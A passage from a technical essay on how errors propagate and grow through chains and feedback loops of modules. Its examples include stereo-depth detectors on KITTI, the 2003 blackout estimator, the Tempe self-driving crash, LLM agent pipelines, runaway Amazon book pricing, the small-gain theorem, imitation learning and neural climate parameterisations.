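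Any of the three parts can grow when the upstream model improves. The upstream error grows if the upstream test rewards something the downstream task doesn't need. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may do so by giving all dogs nearly the same internal description. A downstream model that uses those descriptions to identify dog breeds then has less information for telling the breeds apart.

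To illustrate approximation error, Wu and colleagues use an upstream model that places each example at a point on a plane and a downstream model that separates two classes with a straight line. The improved upstream model places the points closer to their true positions, but separating the classes there requires a curved boundary, so the straight line does worse than before. In their example of estimation error, the downstream model can draw curves but has only six labelled examples to learn from. The improved points require a more complicated curve, and six examples aren't enough to find it.

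A system with two upstream modules can also depend on their errors cancelling. For example, one module might estimate the electricity used by homes, another the electricity used by offices, and a third might add the two estimates. If homes use 60 megawatts and offices use 40, but both modules count 5 megawatts of office demand as home demand, their estimates are 65 and 35, and the total of 100 is correct. If an engineer then corrects only the home module, the total falls to 95. Retraining the third module won't help if the misassigned amount varies from hour to hour and neither output reveals it.

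Wu and colleagues give similar examples for classifiers and call the resulting loss upstream compatibility error. In another of their examples, the improved model's outputs become identical to those of the second upstream model, so the downstream model loses the extra information that the old version provided. They concede that these examples may look contrived, but argue that related training targets, such as clicks on an advertisement and purchases after a click, can produce the same patterns.

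Wu and colleagues used KITTI, a public collection of street scenes recorded from a car. The first model in the chain estimates disparity, the sideways shift of a point between the images from a left and a right camera. A fixed formula converts disparity into distance, which gives a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate models then use the points and the images to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained one disparity model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second model had the lower disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28.

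They trained two types of detector, P-RCNN and F-PTNET, on the outputs of each. The table gives average precision for three-dimensional boxes, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. The last column gives the detectors' scores with the true disparities.

| Task and detector | Baseline disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
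| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN, trained on nearby people only | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET, trained on nearby people only | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

Car detection became slightly worse with both detectors. Wu and colleagues think the upstream error probably increased, because the improved model was more accurate for nearby points but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the scenes are fairly far away. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity, so a small disparity error causes a distance error that grows with the square of the distance. The same disparity error therefore causes a distance error 16 times as large at 40 metres as at 10 metres, which the disparity test did not take into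 account.

On pedestrians, P-RCNN lost almost seven points, while F-PTNET's score hardly changed, although it fell from 50.49 to 48.29 on a second measure, which scores the boxes as seen from above. These results need a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved disparity model was more accurate. The training data had included pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues suggest that noisier points for distant people made it harder for the detectors to learn what a person looks like. This would be a downstream approximation or estimation error. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the improved disparity model.

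This check supports their explanation, but only F-PTNET clearly beat its score with the baseline model and the full training data. P-RCNN reached 34.20 with the improved model and nearby training, about the same as its baseline score of 34.42. The declines for cars are only about one point, which chance differences between training runs could explain, and the published scores have no error ranges from repeated training. P-RCNN's loss of seven points on pedestrians is less likely to be due to chance. All these effects are small next to the 18 to 28 points that perfect disparities would have added, so a large upstream improvement would very likely have helped.

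### An outdated line status in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the midwestern and northeastern United States and Ontario. The *Interim Report* (2003) on its causes put the population of the affected area at 50 million. One of the failures that afternoon was in a chain of software at MISO, the organisation responsible for monitoring grid reliability across much of the Midwest. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces this software failure almost minute by minute.

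A state estimator combined measurements from the grid with a list of which lines were in service to produce a consistent estimate of the voltages and flows across the network. A contingency analysis then used that estimate to simulate the loss of individual lines or power stations and warn operators if any single loss would cause trouble.

State estimators are usually a form of regression, though they work from current measurements instead of historical records. The standard method is weighted least squares, which chooses the voltages x that minimise

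Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ².

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value that the network model predicts for it, and σᵢ is the typical error of that meter. The functions hᵢ depend on which lines are in service. Suppose 100 megawatts normally divides equally between two identical lines, and one line is out. The meters correctly show 100 megawatts in total and 100 on the remaining line. If the estimator's model still includes both lines, it predicts that the remaining line carries half the total. No estimate of the total can then fit both readings. If both meters have equal weight, the best estimate is 120 megawatts, which misses the measured total by 20 and the line measurement by 40.

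MISO's estimator had this problem twice. At about 12:15 it produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch, because a line in Indiana was out of service and no one had yet set up the automatic link that should have updated its status. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes so that he could investigate. He corrected the line's status and had good results from both programs by 13:07, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on before he went to lunch.

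At 14:02 the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio touched a tree and shut down. The line was in an area PJM monitored, and its status didn't feed automatically into MISO's estimator either. When staff restarted the automatic runs at about 14:40, the estimator failed again. An engineer suspected Stuart-Atlanta, but at 15:09 an operator wrongly told him that the line was in service. The staff didn't check with PJM until about 15:29. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and both programs were running fully automatically again by 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

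The delay mattered because the grid further north, around Cleveland and Akron, became vulnerable at 15:05. Until then it could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, but after another line tripped, it no longer had that margin. MISO's programs should have warned of this promptly. The Task Force's simulations showed that the loss of Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on the Cleveland-Akron area. It contributed to the blackout only by stopping the estimator.

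The estimator at least failed visibly. Its mismatch exceeded a set limit, so the contingency analysis had no usable input and staff knew something was wrong. A regression model in the same position would normally have passed on a plausible number.

The Task Force placed MISO's failure in the last of four groups of causes, inadequate support from the organisations that oversee reliability, along with the lack of joint procedures between MISO and PJM. The other three groups concerned FirstEnergy, the utility that served the Cleveland-Akron area. FirstEnergy had not studied how vulnerable its system was to voltage problems. Its alarm software failed shortly after 14:14, and for over an hour nobody in its control room realised that its computers were malfunctioning. It had also neglected to trim trees, and they disabled three of its major lines. FirstEnergy had its own tools for contingency analysis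 but didn't use them. A working estimator at MISO would have made an earlier warning more likely, but MISO lacked formal authority over FirstEnergy, so it is uncertain whether a warning would have prevented the blackout.

### A discarded tracking history in the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software failed to predict where she was going. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains why in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

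The software first classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Another part then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. If the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. An object reclassified as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary.

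| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
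| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors kept detecting her, and her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the system discarded them each time the classifier gave her a new label. The path prediction was therefore very sensitive to the classifier's output, because a change of label could make the system treat a moving object as stationary. This sensitivity came from a rule that engineers had written, not from how well a model fitted its training data.

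The lost time left the car too little room to stop. With the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed roughly 42 metres. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, but about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds, when the software first recognised the danger. To guard against false alarms, another rule then suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over.

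A stable but wrong label would not have been enough to save her, because the software expected both vehicles and bicycles to follow the lane. Even a correct label might not have led to a correct prediction, because the software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their movement if it classified them consistently. Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

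After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed, and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation used a later version of the whole system, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the previous positions.

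The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her mobile phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to counter the complacency that automation can cause, and attributed all three to a weak safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking, which removed a safeguard that didn't depend on Uber's classifier.

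### Chains of language-model agents

Many recent systems consist of several language-model agents that exchange messages, each performing a role such as planning or checking. The messages are ordinary text, so almost any output is valid input for the next agent, and a range check can't reject a false statement.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the size of the study's collection as 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The categories are probably more durable than the frequencies, but they don't measure how far an error travels.

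*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how an error can seem more credible as agents pass it along. In one case, a sequence of agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, but the chain still produced a confident answer.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements of individual agents can predict how an error affects the whole system. They ran the same question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error, and had another language model score the difference between the two runs at each agent's input and output. The scores covered four kinds of error, including false facts and hallucination. They used these scores to fit a matrix for each agent that relates differences in its input to differences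 in its output. Multiplying the matrices along the workflow predicts the effect on the final answer. This is the same method as the earlier calculation with sensitivities of 0.8 and 2, but it uses matrices because one kind of error in an agent's input may produce another kind in its output.

The method was good at ranking conditions by how strongly they would respond to an inserted error. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measurements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a single matrix fitted directly from the inserted error to the final answer. It was much worse at predicting the size of the responses, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct matrix. An engineer could therefore use the method to find the most fragile arrangement, but not to decide whether that arrangement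 is safe enough.

Subtracting the deterioration that each agent had inherited from earlier ones also helped to locate faults. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function, this method identified the faulty agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most.

There are reasons for caution about these results. The scoring model agreed well with stronger models on factual errors but only moderately on hallucination, and that check didn't cover the older scores used for the ranking results. The matrices also contain no negative numbers, so the method can't represent errors that arrive by different routes and cancel, such as those of the home and office modules. Finally, in these workflows, an error passed from agent to agent did less damage than a fault in data that they all read. Inserting an error at one agent lowered accuracy by about 2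 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received it.

Short tests can understate propagation, because an error at the last step has no later step to affect. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) measured propagation in sequences of tool calls, in which a model repeatedly uses outside software. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed no loss from propagation over four steps, but six of its seven errors occurred at the final step. Over six steps, the loss was 0.19, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.35. A newer and smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 steps, so these tasks can't show how it would handle one.

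In longer tasks, an error may not become visible until several steps after it occurs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first symptom.

Facts that an agent had made up usually surfaced within about five steps, while misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps. In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, one of the systems in the study, the run contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. Because the study selected failed runs, it can't show how often agents notice and correct an error before it does harm.

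Errors can also fade. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) tracked errors across the turns of a conversation with a single model that stores notes for later use. The errors spread strongly over the first few turns and then gradually declined, as they would in a chain with a sensitivity below 1. But an error that disappeared from the model's answers could remain in its notes, and a targeted question could still bring it out.

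## How feedback between modules makes small errors grow

In a feedback loop, an error can return to the module that made it, multiplied by the loop gain. A gain of 0.5 halves the error on each trip, so it soon disappears, but a gain of 1.27 makes it about 11 times as large after ten trips.

### Two pricing programs

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes a feedback loop between the prices of two Amazon booksellers. Both were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, a gain of about 1.268.

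The day after his lab noticed the prices, Eisen saw the more expensive copy reach $3,536,675.57. After eight more rounds, it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's rule then lowered its price to $134.97. A price of $135 that grows 27% a round passes $23 million in about 51 rounds.

Eisen worked out both rules from the posted prices, and they make commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and needed to charge enough to buy the other copy if someone ordered it. Tested alone on past prices, each program would have done exactly what its owner wanted. Both programs used fixed rules rather than learned models, so the loop became unstable without a bad fit or unfamiliar data.

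A loop gain below 1 would not have guaranteed sensible prices. If bordeebook had also undercut its rival by a factor of 0.9983, the gain would have been about 0.997, and both prices would have drifted towards zero, halving about every 204 rounds. Eisen noted that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices. A price ceiling would have stopped the growth at the ceiling but would not have changed the gain below it.

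### Two stable modules, one unstable system

Many loops act continuously instead of in daily rounds. Let x and y be the outputs of two modules, measured as departures from their normal values, and suppose that each module responds to the other:

dx/dt = −x + ky

dy/dt = −y + kx.

The term −x pulls x back towards normal, while ky pushes it in proportion to y. If an engineer tests the x module alone, with y held constant, x settles at ky and any disturbance shrinks as e^(−t). The y module passes the same test, and both modules pass for every value of k.

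Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that the sum x + y grows at the rate −1 + k and the difference x − y at the rate −1 − k. A disturbance dies away if its rate is negative.

| | k = 0.8 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of x + y | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Growth rate of x − y | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| x after 20 time units, starting from x = 0.01 and y = 0 | 0.00009 | 0.27 |

Suppose two modules compute x and y, each using the other's output, and each module multiplies a lasting change in its input by k. A change in y then changes x by k times as much, which changes y by k² times the original amount. This loop gain is 0.64 when k = 0.8, so errors shrink with each pass, and 1.44 when k = 1.2, so they grow. Testing either module alone would not reveal whether the loop is unstable, because that depends on the product of the two couplings.

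Comparing the modules' outputs would not reveal it either, because when k = 1.2, the difference between x and y shrinks while both grow.

Stability also depends on the sign of the coupling. Suppose y pushes x up, but x pushes y down, so the second equation becomes dy/dt = −y − kx. A disturbance then oscillates, but its amplitude decays as e^(−t) for every k. The loop is stable even with a gain of 1.44 or 100, because a disturbance that has gone round the loop opposes the original one.

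### The small-gain theorem

Engineers would like to tell whether a loop will be stable by measuring each module separately. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, sought conditions that would let them do this without assuming that the modules are linear or stay the same over time. One result was the small-gain theorem.

The theorem needs a measure of how much a module can amplify a signal. *Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, from a course at Lund University, defines the size of a signal u as

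‖u‖ = √(∫ u(t)² dt),

and the gain of a module S as the largest possible ratio of output size to input size:

γ(S) = sup ‖S(u)‖ / ‖u‖.

The "sup" runs over all input signals of finite size, including ones the module has never received. Suppose two modules S₁ and S₂, each with a finite gain, feed each other. The theorem guarantees that the loop is stable if

γ(S₁) × γ(S₂) < 1.

In words, if no signal can come back larger after passing through both modules, then bounded disturbances from outside can produce only bounded signals inside the loop. The proof adds up what reaches the first module. Let r₁ and r₂ be the outside disturbances to the two modules, and e₁ the total signal entering the first. Then e₁ consists of r₁ plus whatever the second module sends back, which gives

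‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖r₁‖ + γ(S₂)‖r₂‖) / (1 − γ(S₁)γ(S₂)).

This also shows how much a stable loop can amplify a disturbance. In the example with k = 0.8, the product of the gains is 0.64, so a disturbance r₁ can produce a signal at most about 2.8 times its size (1/0.36). If the product is 0.99, the limit is 100 times. A stable loop whose gain product is just below 1 can therefore turn a small error into a large one.

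The theorem is conservative, meaning that many stable loops fail its condition. It uses only the sizes of signals, so it ignores whether the returning signal adds to the disturbance or opposes it. In the Lund lecture's example, a module with a gain of 2 has its output multiplied by K and subtracted from its input. The small-gain theorem proves stability only for K below 1/2, whereas Nyquist's theorem, an exact test for linear loops, proves it for every K from 0 upwards.

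An engineer who only partly knows how a module behaves can get an intermediate guarantee of stability. Suppose the feedback in the same example is nonlinear, and the engineer knows only that it always lies between 0 and K times the module's output. A different test, the circle criterion, then proves that the system is stable when K is below 4.

The small-gain theorem is difficult to apply to a fitted module because the gain γ must hold for every possible input, and the largest amplification seen in test data is only a lower bound on γ. If the measured gains of two modules multiply to 0.7, the loop is probably stable in the tested conditions, but this does not establish the theorem's much stronger guarantee of stability for all inputs.

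### How delay destabilises a loop

A pure delay doesn't change the size of a signal, so its gain is 1. A loop that satisfies the small-gain condition therefore stays stable however long its signals are delayed, which partly makes up for the theorem being conservative.

Loops that depend on a correction opposing the error have no such protection. For example, the pair in which y pushes x up and x pushes y down, with k = 1.2, is stable without delay. It becomes unstable if each module's output takes more than about 1.5 time units to reach the other, because corrections then arrive after the disturbance has begun to reverse, so they push it further in its new direction. With k = 0.8, no delay can destabilise the pair.

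The shower with the long pipe can be put into numbers. Suppose the water is 10 degrees too cold, and every second the person turns the tap by enough to remove 90% of the error they feel. If each turn takes effect by the next second, the error goes from 10 to 1 to 0.1. If it takes two seconds longer, the error (in degrees too cold) runs

10, 10, 10, 1, −8, −17, −17.9, −10.7, 4.6, 20.7, 30.3.

The water becomes 17.9 degrees too hot and then 30.3 degrees too cold. With two extra seconds of delay, the loop is stable only if each correction is less than 62% of the error. With five extra seconds, the limit is 28%.

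Replacing a module with a slower one can destabilise a feedback loop even if the new module is more accurate. The new module would still score higher if it were tested in isolation and only for accuracy.

### Gain outside familiar conditions

The gain of a nonlinear loop is a local slope, so it can differ from one operating condition to another. Suppose that one trip round a loop turns a disturbance x into

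0.8x + 0.2x³.

The slope of the loop's response is 0.8 near zero and 0.8 + 0.6x² at a disturbance of size x. An engineer who tests the loop with disturbances of up to 0.3 will find that each trip around it shrinks them by at least 18%, but the loop amplifies disturbances larger than 1. After eight trips, a disturbance of 0.9 has fallen to 0.41, while one of 1.1 has grown to 133, although its first three trips take it only to 1.15, 1.22 and 1.34.

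The error grows slowly at first because the cubic term is small near 1 and dominates only further out. Each trip around the loop moves the system further from the conditions the engineer tested, where the gain is higher, so the next trip moves it further still. One unusual event, such as an extreme cold snap, is enough to start this growth if it pushes the system past the threshold.

The cubic term in this example could come from a polynomial model, whose slope keeps rising outside the range of its training data. A random forest's output stays constant there, so it can fail to correct a growing disturbance. Suppose a process multiplies any disturbance by 1.1 at each step, and a fitted controller subtracts 0.3 times the disturbance. The net factor is 0.8, so the system is stable. If the training data contained no disturbance above 1, a forest will subtract at most 0.3, however large the disturbance.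 A disturbance of 2 becomes 1.9 and continues to shrink, but a disturbance of 4 becomes 4.1 and grows without limit. The threshold is 3, where the process adds as much as the controller removes.

The loop gain can also be unknown when familiar values occur in new combinations. If the earlier model, whose weights could be either (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2), formed part of a loop, the record would not be enough to determine the loop's gain.

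### A learned solver inside a fluid simulation

Zhao and Li (2024), in *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Machine Learning-Augmented Hybrid Simulation*, studied a loop between a neural network and a conventional program that simulates a fluid such as water. At each time step, the program updates the fluid's velocities without the effect of pressure, calculates the pressure from those velocities, and uses it to correct them. The pressure calculation takes most of the computing time, so Zhao and Li replaced it with the neural network, which they fitted to velocities and pressures from an accurate simulation.

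The network's error on such data was only 10⁻⁵. When the network ran inside the simulation, the flow was rough and physically impossible after 160 steps, and the simulation had blown up by step 240. The conventional part still worked as designed, but its input now included the network's pressures, and the network's input included the velocities those pressures had produced.

Zhao and Li split the error after each step into the error already present, the network's error on the correct flow, and a further error that arises because the network and the conventional program are working from the wrong flow. An isolated test measures only the network's error on the correct flow. The further error pushes the simulated flow away from the training data, which makes the network less accurate. Zhao and Li call the result a "vicious cycle".

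One test of whether the size of the network's error was to blame used a simpler system, a simulation of two substances that react and spread. A network supplied the reaction term. A comparison version used the exact reaction term plus random noise with the same average squared error as the network. The noisy version stayed much closer to the correct result, so the size of the error in an isolated test was a poor guide to how much it distorted the simulation.

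The comparison doesn't prove that feedback amplified the network's errors. A network tends to repeat its error in similar states, and repeated errors can add up without any amplification, whereas fresh random errors partly cancel from step to step. Zhao and Li did not run the comparison on the fluid, and the simulation of the reacting substances never blew up.

Their analysis of linear systems makes the case for amplification more directly. Suppose a quantity z follows

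dz/dt = 0.5z − y,

where the correct module supplies y = z. Then dz/dt = −0.5z, and any disturbance to z dies away. Now suppose z was zero throughout the training data. Any weight on z fits those data perfectly, and a method that prefers small weights gives y = 0. The fitted module scores perfectly in an isolated test, but the coupled system now follows dz/dt = 0.5z. A disturbance of any size grows 148-fold in ten time units.

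The record contained only zero values of z because the correct module had been holding z there. The better a control module works, the less can be learned from its records about what happens without it. Zhao and Li reduced the problem by penalising the network during training for outputs that would push the simulation away from the data. In a linear test, a stronger penalty delayed the rapid growth longer but did not remove it. Neural networks placed inside climate models have produced growing waves in a similar way.

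### Errors of a module that acts

A module that chooses actions forms a feedback loop with the system it controls. Engineers train many such modules by imitation, recording what an expert does in each situation and fitting a model to predict the expert's action. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the usual statistical theory does not apply to such a model, because its actions influence its later inputs.

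Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound. Suppose the model chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. The task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The model's expected total cost J(π) and the expert's J(π*) then satisfy

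J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The model can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. After a mistake, it may be in situations the expert never encountered, where its accuracy is unknown. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a model that always received the expert's situations would make 0.1 mistakes on average. The bound allows an extra cost of 10. Ross and colleagues describe a prediction task that comes close to this. The model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, but in use it receives its own last prediction instead of the correct item. For the same values, their formula gives 4.7 mistakes on average. Quadratic growth is therefore possible, but it is the worst case and shouldn't be assumed for a typical task.

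Ross and colleagues also give conditions under which the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. First, ε must be the error in situations that the model's own actions produce. Then let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action could cause if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

If an expert driver could always bring the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, u would be small. With u = 5, the earlier figures give an extra cost of at most 0.5 instead of 10. If a single mistake could ruin the rest of the task, u might be as large as T, and the bound would again be quadratic in T. To get a low error in the situations the model itself reaches, engineers usually have to let it act during training and ask the expert what to do in those situations.

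### Exponential growth with continuous actions

These bounds count an action as either right or wrong. That suits a choice from a list, such as a move in chess or the next word in a sentence, but a steering angle almost never exactly matches the expert's. A model that is always wrong by a tiny amount has ε = 1, so the bound becomes T², which is useless.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures the distance between the model's action and the expert's. It assumes that the expert acts smoothly and without randomness, and that the learner learns only from recordings of the expert. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't experiment with it.

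Any disturbance to the system itself also shrinks exponentially, both when the expert controls it and when nobody does. Even so, in a family of tasks built on this system, there is some task for which the error in use is at least about 1.05^H times the error on the expert's recordings, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the model is. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

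This holds for every learning method that produces a "simple" model, meaning one that is smooth, uses only the current state, and has the same amount of randomness, if any, in every state. Better training on the same recordings can't remove the problem.

A small system at the centre of the proof shows where the growth comes from. Its state has two components, p and q, and there are two versions of the system, each with its own expert. Both versions are stable with their own expert and also when left alone. In the recordings that matter, p is always zero, so the two versions look identical. A learner can copy the expert's response to q, but has to guess the response to p. Call this response a. With one choice of the constants in the paper, each step multiplies p by

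1.5 + a in one version, and a − 0.875 in the other.

A disturbance dies away only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. One version therefore requires a value of a between −2.5 and −0.5, and the other requires one between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value satisfies both. Even with the best compromise, a = −0.3125, an error in p grows by almost 19% a step in either version, or about 170-fold in 30 steps.

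The learner can destabilise a system that is stable when left alone. In the version with the multiplier 1.5 + a, p would grow by itself, but q normally pushes it back. The expert's response to q cancels this push, and the expert compensates by also responding to p. The recordings include the response to q but not the response to p, so the learner copies only the cancellation.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on a system built in this way. During training, the networks' error on held-out recordings fell while their error in use rose. Over long runs, even random actions did better than the trained networks, because the system damped the random actions' effects.

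The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but it does not show that they are common. The experiments used a system designed to be difficult, and 1.05 is the growth factor that the proof guarantees for that design, not a measurement from working robots. If the system is unstable without the expert, errors can grow by a factor as large as 2^H, up to a fixed ceiling. This holds for any learning method and any kind of model, provided the system has enough dimensions.

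Errors stay bounded if the learned model and the system together form a stable loop. The error in use is then at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the error on the recordings, where L limits the model's sensitivity, ρ is the factor by which disturbances shrink at each step, and C allows for some initial growth. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the limit is 30 times, however long the task lasts. An engineer who knows how the system responds can select a model that meets this condition. The recordings alone may not be enough to check it, as the two versions of the small system show.

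Varied recordings also help. The error in use grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the expert's states are spread smoothly over every direction, the expert stabilises the system, and the training error is small enough. Randomly nudging the system while the expert is demonstrating can provide this variety. In the small system, these nudges would make p differ from zero, so the recordings would show how the expert responds to p.

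Models that aren't simple can sometimes avoid the growth too. A model with memory can compare its last action with the result to infer which version of the system it is controlling. In action chunking, the model chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. This interrupts the feedback for a few steps, during which the system's own stability damps the error. Chunking prevented exponential growth in the experiments, but it relies on the system being stable without control.

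## Learned components inside climate models

Climate modellers have probably measured this kind of failure more closely than anyone else, because they can rerun a crashed simulation as often as they like, stop it at any step and inspect every value its modules exchanged.

### Two modules and one atmosphere

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, typically 25 kilometres wide or more, and calculates how the temperature, humidity and wind in each box change over time. A conventional solver computes the large-scale flow of air between the boxes. Most clouds are too small for this grid, but they strongly affect conditions in the boxes by releasing heat when water vapour condenses and by carrying moisture upwards. A second module, called a parameterisation, therefore estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a column of boxes from the column's average conditions.

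Traditional parameterisations use simplified physics. The alternative is regression, in which researchers run a much finer simulation that can represent clouds, average its results over boxes the size of the climate model's grid cells, and fit a neural network to the averages. The network's inputs are mainly the temperature and humidity at each height in a column, and its outputs are the rates at which clouds heat and moisten the air there. The fine simulation is too slow to run for many decades, but the network is fast.

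At every time step, the climate model adds up the two modules' contributions:

change in temperature = change due to the large-scale flow + heating from the network

change in moisture = change due to the large-scale flow + moistening from the network.

The network and the solver both read and write the same atmospheric state, so they form a feedback loop. When the network adds heat to the air, the solver moves that air upward, which changes the temperature and humidity the network reads at the next step.

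Rasp (2019), in *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases*, reviewed the first attempts to build climate models with learned components. His group's network had very encouraging scores when tested in isolation, and the group managed to build a stable climate model with it. But small changes to the training data, or to the network's inputs and outputs, soon caused unpredictable crashes.

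### Three networks, two of them unstable

In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (2020), Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues looked for the cause of these crashes in three networks from earlier work. One was trained on an 80-day simulation of the tropics on a planet covered entirely by ocean, with the data averaged from a 4-kilometre grid into boxes 160 kilometres wide. This network crashed the coupled run after six days.

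The other two networks came from a climate model that runs a small two-dimensional cloud simulation inside every column. Each had nine layers of 256 units and learned from about 140 million examples. One ran inside the climate model for years, but the other crashed every run within 2 to 15 days, depending on the starting weather.

The two networks had the same architecture, but the unstable one was trained on data from cloud simulations with 32 columns instead of 8, which made the data harder to fit. Researchers had also spent less effort tuning its training settings. The unstable network predicted too much heating and moistening in moist air where storms form easily. Testing the network in isolation could reveal this weakness, but not that it would crash the climate model within two weeks.

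### From a small wave to a crash

Networks that worked well in a single-column simulation could still crash a model with moving air. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore suspected a feedback through the wind, particularly through gravity waves. These waves, the fastest motions in the large-scale atmosphere, occur when buoyancy pushes air that has moved up or down back towards its original height, and the air overshoots and oscillates.

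The hypothesis has four steps:

1. A small wave lifts some air, which slightly changes the temperature and humidity in the column.
2. The network responds with extra heating and moistening. If these reinforce the wave, it comes back larger, so the loop gain is above 1.
3. While the wave is small, it grows in proportion to its size, and it eventually carries the atmosphere to the edge of the training data.
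4. The network then has to extrapolate. Nothing limits its output there, so it predicts more and more extreme heating until the simulation crashes.

Brenowitz and colleagues tested the first two steps in detail but describe the drift to the edge of the training data and the final blow-up as speculation. Those later steps are plausible given how neural networks extrapolate, although the team did not measure how far the atmosphere had moved from the training data when the crashes began.

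### Predicting the growth of a wave

Small waves grow linearly, so researchers can calculate their growth without running the climate model. Brenowitz and colleagues first computed how much each of the network's outputs changes for a small change in each input. They then combined these sensitivities with simplified equations for a wave in two dimensions, which leave out the Earth's rotation and the average wind. The result has the form

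d/dt (q, s, w) = T (q, s, w),

where q, s and w are the departures of humidity, heat content and vertical wind from their normal values at every height. The matrix T contains both the network's sensitivities and the physics of the wave.

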